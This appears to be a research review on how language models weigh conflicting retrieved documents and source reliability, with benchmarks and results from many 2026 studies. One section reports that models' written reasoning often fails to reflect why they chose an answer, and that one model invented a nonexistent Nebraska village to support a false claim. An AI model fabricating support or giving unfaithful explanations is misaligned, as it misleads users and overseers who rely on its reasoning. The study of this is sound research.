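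Suppose, for example, that yes and no are equally likely at first, and all six reports say "yes". If the reports err independently, their source labels make no difference to the strength of the evidence, and the correct probability of yes is about 0.98. Following the instruction would leave the models with only two of the six reports, which lowers the probability to 0.78.

The instruction was at fault, since Opus and Sol both followed it. The result still shows that following a rule about evidence is different from weighing the evidence. A test that only checked compliance would have given both models full marks for answers that were worse than their original ones.

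GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 of the 744 cases, and in nearly all of those the rule gave the same answer as the starting probability. Its error still fell by 0.014. Luna's original answers had mostly stayed too close to the starting probability, and the instruction moved them in the right direction, even though they rarely matched the rule's answer.

Claude Haiku 5.5 falls between these cases. It gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and at full dependence it treated three identical reports as worth 2.9. The instruction reduced its error by 0.030 at full dependence, where the rule is correct, but increased it by about the same amount at zero dependence. Haiku followed the rule almost equally often in both conditions (729 and 727 of 744 cases). Whether the instruction helped depended on how the reports were related and on the mistakes the model was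 already making.

A more careful instruction did less damage. It said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, but that further original reports from a source may add something, depending on how they came about. This raised the average error by at most 0.0002 for any of the four models. But it also helped less at full dependence, where help was most needed, cutting Haiku's error by 0.003 instead of 0.030.

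The strongest models can also tell a new report from a paraphrase of an old one if they know where each came from. Shao and colleagues replaced one report with either a new report from the same source, an exact copy or a paraphrase. Opus and Sol changed their answers by the correct amount for a new report, and treated copies and paraphrases almost identically. In other settings, information about sources can make models discount distinct documents too. *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), cited by Shao and colleagues, found that statements about where documents came from reduced the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This reduction is small compared with the effect of a single report from the blog, which is about 0.4.

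These results depend on information that a retrieval system rarely has. The prompts stated how often reports were right, which ones shared a source and how strongly they depended on each other. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the prompt described the dependence only in words, without the figures. With the full information, Opus and Sol had both come within 0.001 of the correct probability in all 998 cases. With the verbal description, Opus did so in 319 and Sol in 435. A verbal description can't be expected to allow the same precision, and the prompts also differed in other ways. But most developers would have even less information. For example, they may know that two pages cite the same guidebook without knowing whether the second author checked it.

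## Reasoning explicitly about conflicting documents

A weighted vote leaves out evidence on one page about the reliability of another, such as the museum's remark that the archive has confused two towns. Several methods are designed to use such evidence by having the model state the conflict and reason through it to an answer.

Reasoning explicitly about conflicting documents takes five steps. The model extracts each document's claims, checks whether they conflict, identifies the type of conflict, and judges each side. It then gives one answer, reports several, or declines to answer. ConflictRAG follows similar steps but judges the sides with a credibility formula, while most of the methods below leave that judgement to a language model.

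### Why the kind of conflict matters

Suppose a traveller asks how many platforms a station has, and one page gives two while another gives four. If the first page is older than the station's extension, the answer is four. If the pages describe stations in two towns with the same name, both are right, and the answer should give both numbers and identify the town for each. If a blogger made up the figure of four, the answer is two, and it doesn't need to mention the other figure. The numbers are the same in all three cases, so a system that compares only the numbers cannot determine which answer to give.

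*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi et al., 2025) defines five types of relation between documents and specifies the kind of answer each type calls for. Expert annotators assigned these types in its dataset of 458 questions, each with about nine Google results.

| Type | Example | Expected answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, without doubts | 161 |
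| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | All the valid answers, such as the biggest by area and by passengers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the sides | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | The latest figure, with older ones optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The correct date only | 5 |

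Information is complementary if one person could accept all of it, so the case of the two towns belongs in that row. Search snippets can be too short to distinguish complementary information from a real disagreement. For the question of when Toyota first came, the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. In the full articles, the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave the models longer passages from each page.

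The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, perhaps because search engines rank bad pages low. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a model responds in the right form, but it barely tests whether the model can reject a false report.

### Naming the conflict

Five models named the right type of conflict for 53 to 65 per cent of the questions when the prompt included the definitions and examples. Always choosing "no conflict" would have been right for 35 per cent.

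Cattan and colleagues also tested whether naming the type of conflict improves the answer. A language model judged whether each response had the expected form, and it agreed with human judges on 89 of 100 examples. With an ordinary prompt, 59 to 68 per cent of responses had the expected form, depending on the model. That share rose by 9 percentage points on average when the model first named the type in a separate call, and by 24 points when the prompt supplied the correct type. Supplying the type took only one call, so the 24-point gain can't be due to an extra call.

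Naming the type of conflict improved the form of the answers but changed their facts little. For the 228 questions with one correct answer, about 90 per cent of responses contained it, whether or not the model knew the type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the improvement came from questions with conflicting opinions, where the share of suitable responses rose from 36 to 73 per cent. The share rose only from 74 to 76 per cent on outdated and false information, and fell from 78 to 75 per cent on questions without a conflict. Asking a model to name the conflict mainly gets it to present both sides when opinions differ.

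### Choosing between incompatible answers

When only one side can be right, the model has to judge which. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tests this with three of its six conflict types. In inferential conflicts, one line of reasoning contains a flawed step, as when two explanations of the same symptoms end in different diagnoses. In misinformation conflicts, false evidence is written in the style of a research article. In temporal conflicts, the right answer depends on when each statement was true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

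| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3 | 54.6 | 61.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1 | 51.4 | 64.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |

The study came out in September 2026, but the models it tested date from July 2024 to September 2025. They are all older than the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Shao and colleagues tested, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do. GPT-5 also helped write the conflicting evidence, which may have affected its score.

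The models seem to detect conflicts better than they resolve them. Using Llama 3.1 8B's activations, a simple classifier could distinguish most types of conflicting input from consistent input, with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. (AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random conflicting input a higher score than a random consistent one.) The activations therefore contain information about conflicts, but the model may not use it.

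The order of the documents is one obstacle. The researchers measured each document's contribution to a summary by adding it to every possible selection of the others and averaging the change in the summary's probability. When the documents concerned different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69 per cent of the total contribution to Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, compared with about a third if the shares had been equal. All seven models favoured the first document, and shuffling the documents did not remove this bias because some document always comes first.

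The researchers reduced the bias without asking the model to reason. They recorded the activations when the model read each document alone and when it read all of them together, then used the average difference to shift later activations towards a more even mixture. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 19.5 to 38.7 per cent on temporal conflicts and from 24.8 to 37.0 per cent on inferential ones. The same method raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 10 points on inferential conflicts but by less than one on temporal ones. Some errors that look like poor reasoning may therefore come from an uneven reading of the documents, at least in small models.

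### One agent for each document

Another way to keep the first document from dominating is to assign each document to a separate agent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this with MADAM-RAG, in which the agents debate each other. Each agent is a separate run of the same language model.

1. **Read.** Each agent receives the question and one document, and writes an answer with its reasons.
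2. **Combine.** A further call to the model, the aggregator, compares the agents' answers and writes a joint answer with an explanation.
3. **Reconsider.** Each agent receives the joint answer and the explanation, and keeps or revises its own answer. The debate stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Three documents give different answers to the question "When was Michael Jordan born?" One gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and the third gives 1998, which is false. The aggregator should keep 1963 and 1956, explain that they belong to different people, and drop 1998.

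Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test this. Its 500 questions combine such problems, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents per question. Some answers have more supporting documents than others. Up to two documents per question contain a false answer, which the researchers created by replacing the correct name or date in a real page. Up to two more are irrelevant or of poor quality. A response counts as correct only if it includes every valid answer and no false one.

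The table shows the percentage of correct responses from Llama 3.3 70B on RAMDocs and two existing tests. FaithEval has false documents and one right answer per question, while AmbigDocs has ambiguous names and no false documents.

| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
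| MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |

MADAM-RAG also came first on all three tests with Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o mini. Its lead over the single prompt was smallest on RAMDocs, the test that mixes the problems. With Llama, that lead was nine questions out of 500.

About two thirds of the gain on FaithEval came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers, much as RobustRAG does without any debate. A single round with the aggregator scored 37.8 per cent, 10.5 points above the single prompt. The later rounds, in which the agents respond to each other's answers, added the other 5.3 points. Removing the aggregator from the three-round version lowered the score by 19 points.

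Three rounds with five or six documents also take up to about 20 model calls, compared with one for the single prompt. Wang and colleagues did not give the single prompt a similar number of attempts, so it is unclear how much of any gain comes from the procedure and how much from the extra computation.

It is also unclear what the agents could argue about. If two pages differ only because somebody replaced 1963 with 1998, neither contains a reason to prefer one year. The model can still choose correctly if it remembers the date, if other details on the page don't fit 1998, or if more pages give 1963, but the first relies on memory and the last is a vote. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of false documents from one to three, with one document for each valid answer, every method did worse. MADAM-RAG stayed ahead, while the scores of the single prompt and Astute RAG fell by 46 per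 cent.

### Training on written reasoning

A developer can also train a model to write out the steps. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write a structured trace before the answer. The model first marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting it or irrelevant, and notes the document's main fact and the quality of its source. It then picks one of the five conflict types from Cattan and colleagues. Finally, it writes either an answer with citations or a fixed refusal sentence.

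A panel of language models wrote the labels for 943 training and validation examples and for a separate benchmark of 736. On a sample of 100 documents, the panel's verdicts matched those of most human reviewers 92 per cent of the time.

Training most improved the models' decisions about whether to answer. For 128 benchmark questions, the documents did not support an answer, so the correct response was to refuse. The F1 score for refusals was at most 0.43 for the untrained models and at least 0.83 for the trained ones. Three of the untrained models still scored only 0.30 to 0.53 when the prompt asked them to reason and included worked examples. The trained models kept their scores when Mishra and colleagues cut the prompt from 1,965 words to 40, so they had learned to follow the procedure without the long instructions.

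But refusing when no document supports an answer is different from choosing between documents that support different answers. On 487 questions with a single correct conclusion, training raised the share of correct conclusions in 7 of 12 comparisons and lowered it in the other 5, about what chance would produce. This table shows the results with the longest and shortest prompts.

| Model | Long prompt, untrained | Long prompt, trained | Short prompt, untrained | Short prompt, trained |
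|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.561 | 0.687 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.733 | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.634 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.563 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.627 |

Training looks clearly useful with the long prompt. But the untrained models did better with the short prompt, and with it, three of the four beat their trained versions under either prompt. The trained models may have refused some questions they could have answered, which would lower their scores here.

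Mishra and colleagues tested whether the trace mattered by training two of the models on the same examples with the trace removed. With the short prompt, these models scored lower on every measure than those trained to write the trace, with the largest gap in how often their refusals were justified. This is better evidence for the trace than a comparison with an untrained model. However, the models with traces had 3 to 6 per cent more training examples, their outputs were about ten times as long, and the traces they were trained on included the panel's verdict on every document. A fairer control would train on the same verdicts without the structured reasoning. Mishra and colleagues propose this but have not yet done it.

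They also gave the trained models correct labels for one stage at a time. The correct conflict type improved the form of the response by 0.013 on average, a small but fairly consistent gain. Correct notes on the documents improved the citations and the support for the model's statements. Neither changed the accuracy of the decision to answer or refuse by more than 0.004, but that accuracy was already between 93 and 98 per cent.

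### Settling the conflict before the model writes

Two other systems try to deal with the conflict before the model starts answering. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, Transparent Conflict Resolution, which mainly addresses conflicts between a document and the model's memory. This system uses three numbers instead of written argument.

Two small networks, trained on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences, produce the first two numbers. The first network learns to place a statement close to both its paraphrases and its contradictions, because they share a topic, while the second learns to keep the contradictions away. If the first network places two texts close together and the second places them far apart, the texts probably conflict. The third number estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory. Another small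 network turns the three numbers into vectors and inserts them before the prompt, where they influence the answer as extra words would.

The system raised the F1 score on a test of conflict detection to 84.3, from 71.2 with a plain prompt. Using Llama-3-8B to answer real search questions with one web page each, it was right 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 51.2 per cent for Astute RAG. It added 0.3 per cent more parameters and kept 94 per cent of the model's usual speed, so extra computation is unlikely to explain this gain.

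In practice it behaves much like a confidence gate. The model replaced its own answer with the document's about 42 per cent of the time when the third number was below 0.3, and 4 per cent of the time when it was above 0.7. Removing this number lowered the system's ability to fill gaps in the model's knowledge by about 26 points. A model that is confidently wrong or out of date would therefore still be a problem.

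Ye and colleagues also report that false documents mislead the system less easily, but their figures don't support this. They label the relevant measure as better when lower and report a reduction of 29.3 points. But their table shows a rise from 19.5 to 61.9 for Llama-3-8B, so either the label or the numbers must be wrong.

The system is transparent in that a developer can read the three numbers. From them, the developer can tell that a document probably conflicts with something, but they don't include a reason to prefer either side, such as the museum's remark about the archive's mistake.

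*ArbGraph* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses its reasons in words. The system prepares evidence for long answers, where an early mistake can affect everything after it. A language model breaks the documents into single statements. The system merges statements that mean the same, so that repetition does not count as extra support, and drops those that have little to do with the question. A model then labels pairs of similar statements as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither. The result is a graph with statements as points and these relations as links.

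Each statement has a credibility p between 0 and 1, which the system stores as log-odds. In each round, it looks for contradictions between statements that both have a credibility above 0.3, and ranks them by

(p₁ + p₂) / (1 + |p₁ − p₂|).

A pair's value is high when both statements are credible and their scores are close, since these conflicts most need a decision. A language model judges the top three pairs, using the statements that support either side as context. If it finds the evidence sufficient, the winner's log-odds rise by 0.8 and the loser's fall by 0.8. Only statements that finish at 0.3 or above reach the model that writes the answer.

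Suppose one statement dates the station to 1880 and another to 1886, and both start with a score of 0.5. If the judge picks 1880, the scores become 0.69 and 0.31. The 1886 statement is still just above the limit, so the pair can be judged again. If the judge picks 1880 a second time, the scores become 0.83 and 0.17, and the 1886 statement is removed.

In Niu and colleagues' algorithm, a statement's score changes only when the judge rules on that statement, although they describe the system as passing credibility through the graph. Support links only determine what the judge reads. The change of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 2.2 whether the evidence is strong or barely sufficient, so it is not a likelihood ratio. In the example, the judge sees the same evidence in both rounds, so the second ruling adds no information. It still moves the scores as much as the first, which counts the evidence twice.

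Despite this, the system did well. On LongFact, which measures how many expected facts a long answer contains, it covered 83.3 per cent of them with the small model Qwen3-4B. Ordinary RAG covered 63.5 per cent, and the best competing method, which searches through many lines of reasoning, covered 79.2 per cent. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

| Version | Facts covered |
|---|---|
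| Complete system | 83.3% |
| Judge must always pick a winner | 75.8% |
| No filter for relevance | 74.0% |
| One round of judging instead of several | 72.2% |
| No graph, only separate statements | 66.1% |

Filtering out irrelevant statements therefore added about 9 points, nearly as much as the repeated judging. Without the graph, the system did little better than ordinary RAG, so splitting the documents into statements was not enough. But Niu and colleagues did not choose questions whose documents conflict, and selecting better evidence would help on LongFact even without conflicts. They also did not give each method the same number of model calls.

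One ArbGraph example shows that stating the issue clearly can resolve a conflict. Asked how the United States is related to the East Asia Summit, ordinary RAG concluded that the country was not a member, because one document described a 2017 meeting that the president skipped. ArbGraph distinguished joining the summit from attending a meeting and answered that the country joined in 2011. Both documents were right, so ArbGraph did not need to judge their credibility.

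### Feedback on a finished answer

A system can also look for neglected conflicts after the model has answered. *ConflictScore* splits an answer into claims and has a language model label every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if it has at least one document on each side. The method then calculates two measures. The first is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average, over all claims, of

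contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents).

Lower values are meant to be better. If a model answers that the town had a station by 1900, the archive supports the claim while the blog and the forum contradict it, so the first measure is 1 and the second is 2/3. If the model instead answers that the archive records a station by 1900 but two other pages date it later, all three pages support the sentence, because a document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Both measures are then 0. But if the method splits the sentence into two claims, the scores can get worse, even though the answer is just as balanced.

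Answers score better on these measures when they acknowledge disagreement, and every source counts equally. With the reliabilities from the original example, the archive's answer has a probability of 0.8, but a model that sensibly gives that answer gets a poor score unless it also mentions the other two pages. A low score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is correct.

Even so, the feedback can lead to more accurate answers. The experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Each question came with two answer options and ten search results. In the feedback condition, the model answered, received the conflicts the method had found, and answered again. The control condition used a single prompt that encouraged the model to pay attention to the evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

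| Model | Ordinary RAG | Control prompt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 |

The control prompt alone produced between a quarter and two thirds of the improvement. The feedback added the remaining 0.8 to 2.2 points and required a second answer and many calls to label the documents. A control that only asked the model to reconsider would show how much the conflict labels contribute.

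After feedback on questions where the method found a conflict, the models corrected 37 to 74 per cent of their wrong answers and changed less than 4 per cent of their right answers to wrong ones. In one of these new errors, a model had first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After the feedback, it answered that chewing was illegal too, because several pages that looked authoritative said so. The feedback pointed out the conflict but gave the model no way to tell which pages were reliable.

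### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's explanation may describe how it reached its answer, or the model may have chosen the answer first and added plausible reasons afterward. The difference matters to anyone who uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the answer.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, studied conflicts between a single document and the model's memory. Eight models answered 200 questions, each with a document that supported a wrong answer, and wrote out their reasoning. One version of the prompt presented the document as a new source after the model's own answer. Another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

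The reasoning in these pairs of opposite answers was almost as similar as in pairs where the model gave the same answer twice. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the average similarity was 0.78 for opposite answers and 0.82 for the same answer, compared with 0.14 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. In both responses it recalled that Seki is an astronomer, discovered a comet and teaches guitar, but in one it accepted that there might be a politician of the same name, and in the other it rejected the claim. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

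This suggests that much of the text lists the model's stored knowledge, which stays the same whichever side its answer supports. But similar wording doesn't prove that the reasoning has no effect. The possibility of a second Tsutomu Seki takes one sentence to state, and it is the kind of consideration that should change the answer. The similarity measure may also miss such sentences. It relied on MiniLM, a small program that placed statements and their contradictions in one cluster when Ye and colleagues tested it. A second measure, based on shared words, gave a similar result, but it also gives little weight to a single decisive sentence.

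The reasoning very rarely contradicted the answer openly. Jeripity Venkata searched 2,263 responses that followed the document and confirmed only one in which the model had concluded that the document was wrong. Models more often invented support for the false answer. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. This model presented the false answer as its own knowledge in about 9 per cent of its responses that followed the document. An explanation can therefore be consistent with an answer without providing any evidence that the answer is correct.

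A more direct test is to remove parts of the reasoning, as *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did for short texts with opposing cues, such as a review that praised a film's story and condemned its acting. For three models whose written steps usually made little difference to the answer, steps were necessary 28 to 35 per cent of the time on these texts, more than on most of the other artificial tasks. Models may therefore rely on their reasoning more than usual when information conflicts. However, weighing opposing cues within one short text is much simpler than comparing documents from different sources.

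The trace that Mishra and colleagues use records a verdict on each document, so it would be good for testing whether a model's verdicts on conflicting documents influence its answer. An experimenter could change one verdict from "supports" to "irrelevant", leave the document itself unchanged, and let the model continue from there. If the original answer depended on that document and the model still gave the same answer, the verdict would have had no influence on the answer.

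## Whether models act on the reliability they recognise

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of sources in the same way. They ask the model which source is better, change which source is better, and see whether its answer changes too. Three studies from 2026 made similar comparisons. Models had only the name of a news site in one study, the past records of two observers in another, and a proposed answer they could check themselves in the third.

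### Learning a number from a news site

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Learn2Discern. A model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. In a second message, the researchers give it a number attributed to a news site and ask for its current answer. The number is either correct or too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

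The reliability scores for the 132 sites come from the combined expert ratings of Lin and colleagues. Half the sites score high and half score low. Each half has equal numbers of obscure, moderately popular and very popular sites, so popularity is a poor predictor of reliability. Thirteen models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, completed nearly 670,000 trials.

The main measure, source discernment, is the rank correlation between the size of a model's change and the reliability of the site. It is 0 if the two are unrelated. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. A second measure is how often the more reliable site caused the larger change in trials with the same question and the same error but different sites, with ties counting as half. This was 51 or 52 per cent for every model, where chance is 50.

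The second measure, which compares trials on the same question, is better evidence than the correlation. The questions range from simple trivia to national statistics, so a change of 10 may be large for one question and negligible for another. Because the correlation mixes these scales, even a model that changed its answers in exact proportion to reliability would score well below 1. The second measure avoids this problem, and the models still barely distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones.

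Popularity had a larger effect than reliability, though both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). The model had no information that the researchers had balanced the two, so giving popularity some weight is not in itself a mistake. Giving it more weight than reliability is harder to justify if the model can distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones.

Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate a site's reliability from 0 to 1 and change their answers accordingly. The models' ratings correlated moderately with expert scores (0.41). The size of the change in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings and 0.089 with the expert scores. The researchers conclude that models both misjudge sources and fail to apply their own judgments fully.

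The correlation of 0.46 is hard to interpret. Because the scales are mixed, even perfect use of the ratings would not give 1, so the shortfall looks larger than it is. But the models rated each site after seeing its number. A model that found the number absurd might both rate the site low and keep its own answer for that reason, which would raise the correlation even if the rating had no influence. Asking for the rating in a separate call, before the model sees the number, would prevent this.

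Learn2Discern also measures whether models move more when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. The improvement a claim offers is

|first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|,

and truth discernment is its rank correlation with the size of the change. Scores ran from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Zero is a harsher baseline here than it seems. Suppose the truth is 30, the model's first answer is also 30, and it moves a tenth of the way towards any claim. A claim of 60 moves it by 3 and a claim of 90 moves it by 6, so it moves more for the worse claim. On such questions, equal trust in every claim gives a score below zero.

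Larger and newer models did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment. They were also better at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it, which GPT-5 did 92 per cent of the time. General ability can help a model judge whether a number is plausible, but it helps less with judging a site's reputation, which the model needs to have learned.

The more accurate the models' first answers were on a set of questions, the more often the changes they made in response to claims went towards the truth instead of away from it.

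Instructions helped with some of these problems. The prompt that asked for a reliability rating improved source discernment. A prompt that described Bayesian updating did too, but it made the models change their answers too much and give up more correct ones. Asking a model to decide first whether its original answer was correct helped it keep correct answers.

The prompt format limits what these results show about retrieval. In the ordinary prompt, the model is told only that a named site "said the answer is" some number. There is no article or date, and the user may have misquoted the site. To address this doubt, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had verified the statement, or presented it as a retrieved snippet, and got similar results. It is still unclear how much a news site's general reputation should count on a question such as the ratio of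 pupils to teachers in Angola in 1984, and a sensible reader might not distinguish very strongly between the sites either.

### Swapping two track records

Zhang and colleagues put the sources' track records in the prompt, so the models needed no knowledge of real publishers. In one of their fictional cases, a trusted record shows which of two cabinets held a reference binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about where the binder is, and the model must say which cabinet the evidence suggests it was in at 14:00. The prompt also lists eight earlier reports by each observer, all since checked. One observer was right seven times and the other four.

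A second version of the case swaps the two observers' records and changes nothing else. The swap effect is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses a given cabinet when the better observer supports it, minus the percentage when the worse observer does. A separate call tests whether the model can identify which observer has the better record.

Under the odds rule, the better observer's report multiplies the odds by 7 and the other's leaves them unchanged. If the two cabinets start out equally likely, swapping the records should therefore reverse the choice every time.

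The table shows results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases. The last three columns show changes in percentage points. For text order, the table gives only the size of the change, not its direction.

| Model | Identified the better observer | Swapped records | Independent instead of shared evidence | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
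| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

All seven models could say which observer had the better record, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how much the record affected their choices. For Qwen3.6-27B, the order of the text mattered seven times as much as the observers' records.

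Qwen3.8-27B recognises reliability less well than the table suggests. When both observers had the same record, it almost never recognised that they were equally reliable, while GPT-6 Sol did so 99 per cent of the time. It also got both observers' scores exactly right in only 36 per cent of attempts. But misreading the record cannot fully explain its zero swap effect, because the effect stayed at zero when the prompt included the exact counts.

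The trusted record from 10:00 is a better justification for a small swap effect. It supports one of the two cabinets, and a model that assumes binders seldom move might reasonably choose that cabinet whichever observer is more reliable. Zhang and colleagues measure only the change from the swap and do not count either choice as correct. A small swap effect is therefore weaker evidence of an error than it would be if the model had only the two observers' reports.

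In this comparison, the Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, while the commercial models used their providers' own settings. This difference may also account for some of the gap between 0 and 100.

### Weighing evidence or following one cue

GPT-6 Sol's complete reversal matches the odds rule, but the much simpler rule of always following the observer with the better record would also score 100. Because the model must choose one of two answers, the test cannot show whether it treats that observer as slightly or far more likely to be right.

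GPT-6 Sol scored 0.7 for independence, which seems to support the simpler explanation. In that test, both observers have the same record, and their reports come from either two separate observations or a single one. GPT-5.4's choices moved by 70.2 points, so GPT-6 Sol might appear to be ignoring an important fact.

But a model that weighed the evidence well could get a similar score. If both observers are right half the time, their reports are uninformative whether or not they are independent. If both are right seven times in eight, a single observation may settle the choice, and a second would make the model surer without changing its answer. GPT-6 Sol's other results fit this explanation. Improving both observers' records moved its choices by 94.3 points. In another test, replacing a shared observation with two separate ones moved them by 42.3 points, so it can respond to independence.

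GPT-5.4's large response is harder to defend because its sensitivity to independence differed by only 7.2 points between observers with good records and observers no better than chance. Independence should matter much less when the reports are worthless. Giving it nearly the same weight in both cases is heuristic reweighting, even though independence is a good reason in other cases.

GPT-6 Sol is not a perfect weigher either. Repeating one report moved its choices by 23 points, although a repeat adds no evidence.

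A better test would set the observer with the best record against several with slightly worse records. Suppose one observer has been right in seven cases out of eight, and three independent observers who disagree with the first have each been right in six out of eight. The odds are 27 to 7 that the three are right. A model that weighs the evidence should choose their answer, while a model that follows the best record should choose the first observer's. Asking the model for a probability instead of a choice would also help.

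### Adding a rule about evidence

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the records more by adding text just before the question. They tested four versions of this text: irrelevant material of about the same length, a prose restatement of the facts about each source, the same facts organised as a ledger, and the ledger with a rule. The rule was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of the events, to count repeated reports of the same evidence once, and not to decide by text order alone.

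The table gives the swap effect on all 500 cases, in percentage points.

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made the two larger models use them more. Organising them as a ledger added little, but the rule raised the effect by another 39.2 and 47.2 points. These models evidently could use the records but did not by default. The smallest model's use of records never improved, although the rule made it more sensitive to independence and every version of the added text made it more sensitive to order.

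In the larger models, irrelevant text alone cut the influence of text order by more than half, from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B. This suggests that none of these numbers is a fixed property of a model.

The rule's success could also mean either that it prompted the models to weigh evidence they had neglected or that they simply followed an instruction to pay attention to records. Shao and colleagues found that strong models will follow a rule about evidence even when it makes their answers worse. Swapping records on an unrelated subject would help distinguish the two explanations, but none of the five prompts includes that control.

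### How much of the original answer survives

Kawada and Kellis studied the same problem with proposed answers, mostly numbers from a calculator or a user. They describe the model's response with the formula

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^(1 + a) × exp(φ(y)).

Here q(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y before it sees the evidence e, and p(y | e) is the probability afterwards. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The function φ raises the probability of the proposed answer and is zero for all other answers. The exponent 1 + a is the weight on the model's original probability. For a rational receiver, a is 0 and the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

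Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the station having opened in 1895 and 10 per cent to 1902, which gives odds of 9 to 1. A page that is right 80 per cent of the time gives 1902. Under Bayes' rule, the model should divide its odds by 4, leaving 2.25 to 1 in favour of 1895. If it instead gives its original odds a weight of 0.4, they shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, as if it had been only 71 per cent confident in 1895. Dividing by 4 then gives 0.6 to 1, so the model switches to 1902.

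On multi-step arithmetic problems, the measured weights in nine models from the Llama, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families were between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its original view less weight than Bayes' rule requires. The formula is an approximation, because evidence for one answer also shifted the probabilities of others, but it describes the change in the proposed answer's odds well.

A weight below 1 on the model's original view might be a sensible correction for overconfidence. The arithmetic problems were ones the models sometimes got wrong, and on 77 to 96 per cent of the eligible problems, a model initially gave its leading wrong answer more support than the correct one. However, the weight also depended on the source of the proposed answer. It was 0.30 to 0.85 when the number came from a user and 0.00 to 0.44 when it came from a tool, and it was lower for tools in all nine models.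 The model's original view is equally reliable in both cases, so a more trusted source should increase φ without also reducing the weight on that view.

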